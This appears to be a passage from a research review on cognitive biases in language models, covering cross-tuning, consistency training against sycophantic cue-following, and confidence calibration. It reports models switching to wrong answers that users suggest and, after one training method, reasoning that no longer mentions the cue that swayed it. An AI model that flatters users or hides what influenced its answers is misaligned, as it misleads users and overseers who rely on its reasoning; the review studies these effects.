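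The swap, which Itzhak and colleagues call cross-tuning, fine-tunes OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2. If instruction data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores. Instead, exchanging the data moved the average framing score by 0.05 in OLMo and 0.02 in T5, while OLMo and T5 differed by more than 0.35 when fine-tuned on the same data. The average anchoring scores also differ more between base models than between datasets, but they vary too much across seeds for a firm conclusion.

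A clearer result comes from one of the belief bias scores, which measures whether a model accepts valid arguments more often when their conclusions are believable. Before tuning, both base models scored within 0.04 of zero. Afterwards, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they had trained on. Something in the base models determined the direction of the bias, although the bias became visible only after tuning.

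To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues put each model's 32 scores in a list, called a bias vector, and measured the distances between these lists. They grouped the models by base model and then by instruction data, and checked which grouping put similar models together. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is a model's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. For the grouping by base model, the average distance was 1.18 within groups and 1.33 between them, which gives a score of about 0.11. The reported score, an average over the individual models, is 0.104.

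The table compares the groupings. The middle column uses 6,000 scenario scores instead of the 32 averages. The last column also uses scenario scores, from six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on a set of ChatGPT conversations.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
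| Same instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Same base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

An algorithm sorted the OLMo and T5 models into two groups using only their scenario scores, and the groups matched the base models with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, that instruction data adjusts them slightly, and that chance adds some variation.

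The comparison supports ranking pretraining above instruction data, but a score of 0.104 still indicates a lot of overlap between the groups. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. "Pretraining" here also includes every other difference between the base models, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, so the result for them is useful, but six models is a small sample.

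The amount or method of fine-tuning may also matter more than the swap suggests. The developers' version of T5, fully fine-tuned on Flan, scored 0.44 for framing, four times the average of the three LoRA versions. The original tuned OLMo scored 0.35. T5 therefore scored slightly higher than OLMo in the original models, whereas OLMo scored much higher in the swap, where the gap looked like an effect of pretraining.

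### A bias that every dataset adds

Comparing distances also can't reveal an effect that all instruction tuning has in common. Suppose that a model's bias vector is a sum,

$$v = p + d + c + \text{noise},$$

where $p$ depends on the base model, $d$ on the particular instruction dataset, and $c$ is whatever any instruction tuning adds. When one subtracts one model's vector from another's to find the distance, $c$ cancels out. It could be larger than $p$ and $d$ together and the groupings would look the same. The swap therefore doesn't contradict *Instructed to Bias*, which compared models before and after tuning.

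Newer before-and-after comparisons suggest that $c$ can be large for some biases. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that a wrong option is probably right, or a fake earlier answer from the model. They counted how often models switched from the correct answer to the wrong option when the cue was added. In four of five families, the base model switched at less than 5% of the tuned version's rate. OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after each training stage, switched in 5.3% of cases before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7% after.

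They also tested whether the base models had a hidden form of the bias. They used a probe on the base models' activations to separate the prompts on which the tuned versions had shown the bias from those on which they had not. The probe did only slightly better with the cue in the prompt than without it. This is some evidence that tuning created much of the susceptibility, although the probe used only the activations at the last token of each prompt.

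The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was the only one whose base model followed the cues more often than the tuned one. Gupta and colleagues note that its developers had used instruction-tuned models to write some of the pretraining data, so the base model may already have learned some of an assistant's habits. That possibility weakens a similar comparison in *SoundnessBench* (2026), which asks models to judge whether research ideas are sound. The base version of a newer Qwen model recognised 19.0% of the unsound ideas and the tuned version 19.2%. The model's excess optimism probably didn't come from its own instruction tuning, but it could still have come from text written by other tuned models.

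Anchoring doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Owusu and colleagues found it in the base versions of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Instruction tuning strengthened the pull of both low and high anchors in Qwen. In Llama, it increased the pull of low anchors from 3.5% to 6.3% of the range of the options but reduced that of high anchors from 4.2% to 2.3%. The effect also became less consistent, with the share of questions on which both anchors pulled the answer toward themselves falling from 93% to 66% in Qwen and from 85% to 58% in Llama.

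### Confidence and anchoring

Owusu and Feldman offer a partial explanation in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026), which compares base, instruction-tuned and distilled (trained on another model's answers) versions of Llama and Qwen. The more confident a model was in its answer, the less an anchor shifted that answer, whether or not it was right. Training after pretraining changed the strength of this link.

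Arithmetic shows why confidence could protect a model from anchoring. Suppose a model is choosing between its own estimate and the anchor, and reading the anchor doubles the odds of the anchor's value. If the model first gives its own estimate 60% and the anchor's value 40%, the anchor's share rises to 57%, making it the more likely answer. If the model starts at 95% and 5%, the anchor's share rises only to 9.5%, and the model's own estimate remains the more likely answer. The calculation doesn't depend on whether that estimate is correct.

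A remedy that only made a model more confident could lower its anchoring score without making its answers more accurate. A model that assigns its own wrong estimate a probability of 95% instead of 60% is harder to anchor but more overconfident. Fine-tuning a model on its own anchor-free answers might have this effect, because it makes those answers more probable whether or not they are true. Preference training can also raise confidence, so the risk isn't limited to remedies for anchoring. An experiment on anchoring should therefore report accuracy and calibration along with the anchoring score, to show whether a remedy may have reduced anchoring by increasing overconfidence.

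The correlation that Owusu and Feldman found doesn't prove that raising a model's confidence would reduce anchoring, because confident answers may differ from unsure ones in other ways. To test this directly, researchers could train a model to be more confident without teaching it new facts, then measure how far anchors shift its answers.

### Small corrective fine-tunes

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to address biases during pretraining, because biases persist through instruction tuning. Their results are weaker evidence against fine-tuning than this implies, because Tulu-2 and Flan teach models to follow instructions and perform tasks and were not designed to remove biases. A model can keep a bias through 350,000 examples because few of them penalise it. The forecasting experiment needed only about 30,000 because every target was a rational forecast.

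*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether a bias's origin affects how easily a small fine-tune can remove it. It studies a different kind of bias, a model's tendency to keep giving the same answer when many would do. Vo, Dang and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B to choose a random popular butterfly, and it answered "Monarch" all 30 times. It gave the same answer in 93% of 30 everyday versions of the question, such as which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. They call such a bias deep. A shallow bias depends on the wording. For example, the model picked 42 as a random number 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time in everyday versions.

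Across 4,442 such questions, deep biases came mostly from pretraining. They affected 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% after all later training, while shallow biases rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Vo and colleagues then tried two remedies on the instruction-tuned version: a system instruction to give varied answers, refined by an automated search, and LoRA training on 60 questions, each paired with many different valid answers. The table gives the percentage of questions with each kind of bias.

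| Remedy | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| System instruction | 9.2 | 19.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 6.3 | 14.7 |

Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove because these fell by fewer percentage points, but there were also fewer of them to begin with. The instruction removed 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones, which fits their conclusion. Fine-tuning removed about 42% and 41%, which is not a clear difference. These are net figures, and some deep biases may have become shallow ones. A bias from pretraining can therefore respond to a small fine-tune, at least when the training examples show the behaviour the researchers want.

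The amount of fine-tuning data may still matter. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined the models that score answers in preference training. Those built on Llama and those built on Gemma began with different leanings toward words about achievement and words about warmth. The gap narrowed as training data increased, but in one design it was still pronounced after more than 630,000 preferences. Like instruction data, those preferences weren't chosen to remove the gap.

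None of these experiments tests the same bias-correcting data on models with different pretraining. Cross-tuning on such data, with several seeds for each base model, would show whether a remedy developed on one model works on another. A further round of ordinary instruction tuning could then show whether the original bias returns.

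## Training for the same answer with and without the biasing text

Consistency training targets a bias directly, unlike the instruction data in the swap experiments. Researchers add text to a question to favour a particular answer, then train the model to answer as it did without that text. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained a model against one bias and tested it on eight others. Few other experiments have tested a remedy on biases left out of training.

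### A date question with a hint

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) starts with a question that contains no biasing text. In one example, Jane thinks today is 3/11/2002, but it is actually March 12, and the model must pick the date one week ago from six options. The model reasons step by step, subtracts seven days and picks D, 03/05/2002.

A program then adds a hint to the question, "If you ask me, my answer would be E." Option E is 03/06/2002. The question with the hint and the model's original response, reasoning included, form one training pair. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

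$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x'),$$

where $x'$ is the question with the hint and $y$ is the response to the clean question.

The target is the model's own answer to the clean question, so nobody has to know that D is correct. This makes BCT useful for questions whose answers are hard to check. But if the model had picked B on the clean question, the training would have taught it to keep answering B when the hint was added. BCT can correct only the effect of the hint, so it depends on the model doing reasonably well without it.

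The program picks the suggested option at random, so the hint is sometimes right. If training hints were always wrong, a model undecided between D and E could take a hint of E to mean that the answer is D, and it could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests. With random hints, E is as likely to be suggested when the answer is D as when it is E, so the hint doesn't help the model choose between them. Chua and colleagues wanted the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the hint, "not anti-correlated". A model that learned to distrust every hint would become less accurate when users suggested the right answer.

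### The GPT-3.5 experiment

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such pairs, half of them with written reasoning. The questions came from two sets of science questions and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the hint, and the hint's position in the prompt varied. Training on another 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions helped the model keep following instructions.

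For the self-training control, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model in the same way on questions without the biasing text and its own answers to them. They fine-tuned each version eight times and averaged the results, which was sensible because bias scores can vary a lot between training runs.

The test questions came from other datasets, and the biasing text always favoured a wrong option. The biased reasoning rate is the share of answers that give this option with the biasing text, minus the share that give it without. For the hint, GPT-3.5's rate was 35.5% − 12.5%, or 23 percentage points. After BCT it was 15.6% − 12.5%, or about 3 points. The new rate is 0.14 times the original, a reduction of 86%. For the control, the ratio was 0.72.

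The table gives the rates for the eight held-out biases. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

| Held-out bias | What the prompt does | Before | Control | BCT | Ratio, BCT to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong examples | Gives the same question earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | Questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
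| Black squares | Marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact | Mentions a trivial fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | Gives examples that judge bets by their outcomes | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Earlier answer | Puts a wrong answer in the model's previous turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Wrong argument | Includes a case for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
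| Answer order | Swaps the order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The average fell by 37% with BCT and 12% with the control, so further training on the model's own answers could account for about a third of the improvement. The remaining reduction is still substantial for biases the model never saw in training.

Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern to which biases the training reduced. The wrong examples and the earlier answer both state that a wrong option is correct, as the hint does, yet their ratios are far apart. The researchers offer explanations for the two weakest results. A wrong argument may lead the model to copy flawed reasoning steps instead of just adopting an answer, and answer order involves no biasing text that a model could learn to ignore.

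Varying the hint's wording mattered a great deal. With a single version, the average ratio was 0.80 instead of 0.63, so the reduction was only 20%, not much better than the control's 12%. A model trained on only one wording may learn to ignore that wording and little else.

Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but the control did no better. Accuracy fell more on tasks such as repeating a user's text exactly, mistakes included, dropping from 52.4% to 45.0% with BCT and to 49.5% with the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore instructions that only looked misleading.

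### Would it work for anchoring and framing?

The held-out bias closest to anchoring is the earlier answer, which resembles an anchor the model seems to have set for itself. BCT reduced this bias by only 26%, even though the prompt includes an instruction not to anchor on that answer. The irrelevant fact is more like the number on a slot machine. One prompt, for example, mentions that option B begins with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. BCT cut this effect by more than half, but it was small to begin with. Neither test involves a numerical estimate, so they don't show how much a number would still shift an estimate after BCT.

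None of the eight is a framing effect. The hindsight questions involve gambles, but they test whether the model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. A separate test of reworded questions is more relevant to framing. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each of 600 questions in ten ways, then measured the entropy of the model's answers to each set. Entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and 1.16 bits if they split seven, two and one. BCT did not make the model less sensitive to wording. Entropy averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or the control training.

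Training directly against anchoring would be straightforward, because deleting the irrelevant number gives a clean prompt. In the earlier formula for an anchored estimate, $m + s\,(a-m)$, the training target would be the anchor-free value $m$. The squared error would be $s^2(a-m)^2$, so BCT would penalise the anchor's pull $s$, which fine-tuning on anchor-free questions did not do.

Framing is harder because the odds must be worded somehow, and neither the gain nor the loss version is free of bias. A prompt that states both probabilities, like the paired restatement of Zhang and colleagues, might serve as the bias-free version. Answer order has the same problem, since options must appear in some order. Chua and colleagues list the need for a bias-free prompt as a limitation of their method.

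### Matching outputs or activations

BCT trains a model to write the same response with and without the biasing text, but training could also target the model's internal state. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares the two approaches. Sycophancy here means agreeing with an answer because the user suggested it.

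They first ran a test that needed no training. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, read a question with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the hint. The share of answers that avoided the suggested option rose from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations at a single layer raised the share to only 65%.

Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce the clean activations itself. Its loss is

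$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{0,t,l}(x)\right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(x')$ is the trained model's activation at token $t$ and layer $l$ for the prompt with the hint, and $h_{0,t,l}(x)$ is the original model's activation for the clean prompt. The average covers only the tokens at the end that the two prompts share. If the hint comes before the question, that includes the whole question. When the hint comes last, almost nothing is left to match.

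The table gives the percentage of answers that avoided the suggested wrong option. The DPO column shows results from training the model to prefer the answer given without the hint over the one given with it. The last column shows results from training with GPT-3.5's old answers as targets.

| Model | No training | BCT | ACT | DPO | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
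| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, BCT helped a little, ACT barely helped, and DPO did harm. Training Flash on GPT-3.5's answers also cut its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, so it matters that the targets come from the model itself.

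These tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well on them by avoiding whatever answer the user suggested. Irpan and colleagues describe the hints in training as wrong too, which could teach a model to do this.

The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced the BCT loss.

### Reasoning that no longer mentions the cue

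BCT trains the model to copy the whole clean response, which never mentions a hint, so it discourages the model from mentioning hints as well as from following them. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to resist wrong arguments, then looked at questions on which biasing text still switched the answer to the suggested option. After BCT, both models mentioned that text much less often, including for held-out biases, so their reasoning gave readers less warning of the biases that remained.

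Some of these switches happen by chance, because the models answered each prompt only once. If BCT removes the switches that the text causes, a larger share of the remaining switches are due to chance, and in those cases the text had no influence for the model to mention. This can't explain the whole drop in mentions, since another method reduced Llama's held-out biases by as much but largely preserved the mentions.

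That method, rate matching, rewards only the choice of answer and leaves the reasoning free. For each prompt, the model answers many times. If it picks the suggested option with frequency $p$ after the biasing text and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it, the reward for an answer is

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the answer is the suggested option and 0 otherwise. With $p = 0.40$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$, the suggested option earns −0.21 and any other answer +0.14. When the two rates match, both rewards are zero.

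On GPT-OSS-20B, rate matching lowered the average held-out bias. BCT did not, mainly because it made the earlier-answer bias worse. In principle, rate matching can also work without a clean version of a question, by pulling the model's answer rates on several versions toward their average. That would suit gain and loss wordings, but Imran and colleagues used a clean prompt throughout.

### Ignoring good advice

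Many models are still susceptible to such cues. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested instruction-tuned models from six families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Misleading cues changed between 4% and 98% of correct answers, depending on the model and the cue. The broadest comparison of remedies is in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). The researchers trained two small models with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns, using the same 1,213 questions with suggested answers. The models gave only a letter, without reasoning. The table shows how often a cue turned a correct answer into the wrong one it named.

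| Method | Gemma 2 2B, trained cue | Gemma 2 2B, five held-out cues | Llama-3.1-8B, trained cue | Llama-3.1-8B, five held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Attention matching | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked better on the trained cue than on the others. BCT left Llama's average on the held-out cues unchanged, but results on individual cues moved in opposite directions. After BCT, the earlier answer misled Llama in 58.0% of cases, down from 75.1%, while wrong arguments misled it in 74.3%, up from 50.9%. Rate matching did best, though part of its lead on Gemma came from the model's new tendency to answer D, which it chose on 54% of clean questions.

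Gupta and colleagues also gave the models correct suggestions on questions they got wrong on their own. When the cue came before the answer options, training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. This follows from the training objective, which is lowest when the model ignores the cue altogether. Ignoring a cue from a slot machine is harmless, but a user who suggests an answer often knows something relevant. Adjusting BCT's targets for whether the cue was right mostly weakened the training's effect overall.

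*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) rewards correct answers whether the cue is right or wrong, and the cue is right half the time. The small model Qwen3-4B went from 84.7% to 89.3% accuracy when an expert endorsed the right answer. But this training needs known correct answers, so it loses one of BCT's main advantages.

The position of the cue also made a large difference. Gupta and colleagues trained the models with the cue before the question. When they tested with the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama slightly worse. Training BCT with cues in four positions instead extended its benefit to cues at the end of the prompt in both models, but in Llama it halved the benefit for cues at the front.

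A few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) carried much of the cues' influence. Resetting these heads to their clean values corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the cues' influence, but what remained still passed through the same heads.

Gupta and colleagues then gave the trained models a short round of ordinary instruction tuning. Gemma lost between 19% and 45% of its improvement on the trained cue, depending on the method. But the original model also followed cues more after the same tuning. When the researchers subtracted that increase, they found no clear sign that Gemma had lost its improvement. The results for Llama were less certain.

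All of this assumes that the starting model behaves well on clean questions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT, to models deliberately trained to misbehave. In models whose training had made them sycophantic, every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it.

### A vote among wordings

When every version of a question contains biasing text, the model's answers to several versions can supply the training target. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) have the model answer each question in 4 to 15 wordings. If it gives the same answer to more than half of them, that answer becomes the target for all of them. Questions without a majority answer are left out. A second term in the loss moves the model's probabilities for wordings where it was less confident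 or gave a minority answer toward its probabilities for the wordings where it gave the majority answer most confidently.

Their measure of consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get the same answer. If seven of ten wordings give "yes" and three give "no", it is

$$\frac{7 \times 6 + 3 \times 2}{10 \times 9} \approx 0.53.$$

On 11 language tasks, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct raised this agreement by an average of 11.6 percentage points. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. The majority vote accounted for most of the improvement, since training without the second term still raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4.

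The improvement also carried over to new datasets and wordings. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. Models trained on five wordings also became more consistent on wordings they had not seen, whereas BCT's training on hints had not improved consistency across paraphrases. However, the models were small and chose from fixed labels, and the wordings were templates that didn't favour any answer.

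Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. On a task about word meanings, where the majority answer was often wrong, training raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0%, but the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

The same problem would arise if the majority answer were biased. For framing, a balanced set of gain, loss and neutral wordings might produce a fair vote, but a set with mostly loss wordings would teach the model to give the loss-framed answer for every wording. If every wording of a question contained the same irrelevant number, the model might give the same anchored answer each time, and the training would reinforce it.

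## Overconfidence: feedback in the prompt versus supervised fine-tuning

Consistency training works by deleting biasing text, but overconfidence usually has no such text to delete. Detecting it requires comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy over many questions, so a remedy has to give the model some information about its own record. One remedy puts that record in the prompt, as the score sheet of a game about confidence, and another turns it into training examples. The score sheet lowered stated confidence by a few points. Training on the examples also made models better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, though it made their confidence less accurate on one new subject.

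### Asking a model how sure it is

Models in 2026 are still overconfident when a prompt simply asks for their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and they lowered their confidence too little on harder questions. Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

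Models may be overconfident partly because they trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took four-option questions from MMLU, presented each option in turn as the answer, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They measured confidence as a percentage given by the model, its rating on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", or the probability that it would call the answer true.

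| How the model reports confidence | ECE, answer in model's turn | ECE, answer in user's turn | Extra confidence in model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 18 points |
| Verbal scale | 0.501 | 0.240 | 27 points |
| Probability of "true" | 0.288 | 0.190 | 16 points |

The remedy, which follows from the test, is to have a program copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask about it there. The effect also appeared on arithmetic problems, on questions without listed options, and in GPT-5.2, where moving the answer lowered ECE by 8 to 11 percentage points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, likewise found that models become more confident in an answer because they chose it.

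The percentage and verbal prompts asked whether "your answer" was correct in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position isn't the only cause. Most of the overconfidence comes from training. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence through the probabilities of the answer letters, ECE averaged 0.06 in the base models and 0.19 after instruction tuning. The chat format raised it slightly further, to 0.22.

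These ECE figures are also much higher than they would be if the models had rated only the answers they chose. Three of every four options are wrong, so average confidence should be 25%, and almost anything that lowers confidence will help. A model that gave 25% to every option would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875.$$

Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the average Brier score from 0.547 to 0.352 for percentages and from 0.433 to 0.181 for the verbal scale. Even after this change, the percentages scored worse than a flat 25% confidence would have, and the verbal ratings scored barely better.

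Other prompt changes have had mixed results. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) reports better calibration when a model spreads probabilities over several possible answers than when it gives one number. On questions about medical images, *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found little or no benefit from chain-of-thought or most other prompt changes, though asking for several top guesses did help.

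### Calibration and discrimination

A model that states 25% confidence in every answer can be well calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

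In the earlier example of a model that gets four of five answers right at 80% confidence and two of five at 40%, the six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer is higher in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The equally well-calibrated model that says 60% every time has an AUC of 0.5.

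Subtracting 20 points from the model's confidence in every answer changes its calibration but not its AUC. So a remedy that only makes a model sound less sure can greatly improve ECE without helping anyone decide which answers to check.

### A scored game

The score sheet comes from a computer game for people, described in *The Credence Calibration Game* (Critch, 2015). Critch and two colleagues built it for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Players answer two-choice questions, state their confidence in each answer and receive a score under a logarithmic rule. On average, someone who is right 70% of the time gains 12 points per question by saying 70% and loses 10 by saying 90%. Critch hoped that practice on one subject would improve calibration on others, because the feeling of being sure is the same in all of them.

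*Credence Calibration Game?* (Fang, Zhao and Cheng, 2025) adapted the game for language models. The first version, from August 2025, added a summary of the model's results to later prompts. A later version, REHEARSE, adds the complete record of the game and an instruction to think step by step.

The REHEARSE game has 50 questions with four options each. For a stated confidence $c$, the scores that Fang and colleagues print fit the formula

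$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 30\,\log_2 (c/0.25) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 30\,\log_2 \big((1-c)/0.75\big) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a confidence of 25% scores zero whether the answer is right or wrong. In the first round of one game, Llama-3.1-8B answered B with 80% confidence. The correct answer was A, so the model scored $30 \log_2(0.2/0.75)$, or −57. The feedback included the score and the sentence "You are currently overconfident." The model answered the next two rounds correctly, gaining 53 points at 85% confidence and then 20 points at 40%. Its average confidence was now 68% and its accuracy 67%, so it received feedback that it was well calibrated. This feedback was based only on the two averages and did not reflect that the model had been twice as confident in its wrong answer as in one of its right ones.

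Fang and colleagues tested REHEARSE on four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini) and three benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Average ECE fell by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. They also tested the two parts separately. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. The sum is only an estimate of average confidence here, because a few of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark were close to calibrated from the start.

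| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 | 95% |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 | 91% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 | 94% |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 | 90% |

Most of the 58% comes from the reasoning, which alone cut ECE by 47%. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but left the models' confidence about the same. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, where reasoning raised accuracy from 13% to 85% and ECE fell from 0.833 to 0.133. By the same estimate, the model's average confidence was 96% before and 98% after. Its calibration improved because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence, which won't happen on questions the model can't solve by reasoning.

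The game record lowered confidence by about four points, and its effect was small but consistent. Adding it to the reasoning prompt reduced ECE in all 12 combinations. Without the reasoning prompt, it reduced ECE in 11. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on arithmetic, which was already almost perfectly calibrated. Its ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.049, probably because the record lowered its confidence too much.

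In all of these results, the game questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while the test questions came from other sources and covered other subjects. Fang and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model's overconfidence is a stable disposition, so one game can correct it anywhere. A more modest explanation is that the models were overconfident on most of the benchmarks, and a long reminder of past mistakes made them a little more cautious about everything. Ten rounds worked about as well as fifty. The reported tests did not try replacing the record with the single sentence "You tend to be overconfident" or with another model's record, which could show whether the details of the record matter.

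A simpler prompt did better than the record alone. Asking the model in a follow-up whether its answer was correct lowered average ECE to 0.218 without changing accuracy.

The scoring rule seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a linear rule, in which a right answer earns $c - 0.25$ and a wrong one loses the same amount. This rule creates the same incentive as penalising the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, although they describe it as strictly proper. When an answer is more likely right than wrong, the best strategy is to claim near-certainty, as Critch had shown for a similar rule in the two-choice game. Even so, the average ECE was only 0.011 higher with this rule. The score is never used to update the weights, so the model isn't trained to maximise it. The improvement may come mostly from telling the model that it was overconfident.

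Feedback from real failures has a similar limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming jobs in a row. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one, and the researchers chose the jobs so that each had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. Before each job, the model saw all its earlier results in the prompt, estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat, learned to turn down about half the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth job. Most improved only slightly at telling which jobs they could do, so the extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer jobs.

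### Training on the model's own record

Models may have more information about their mistakes than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in models' activations that gives well-calibrated estimates of whether an answer is right. This direction is nearly unrelated to the one that corresponds to stated confidence. If models do have this information, training might teach them to report it.

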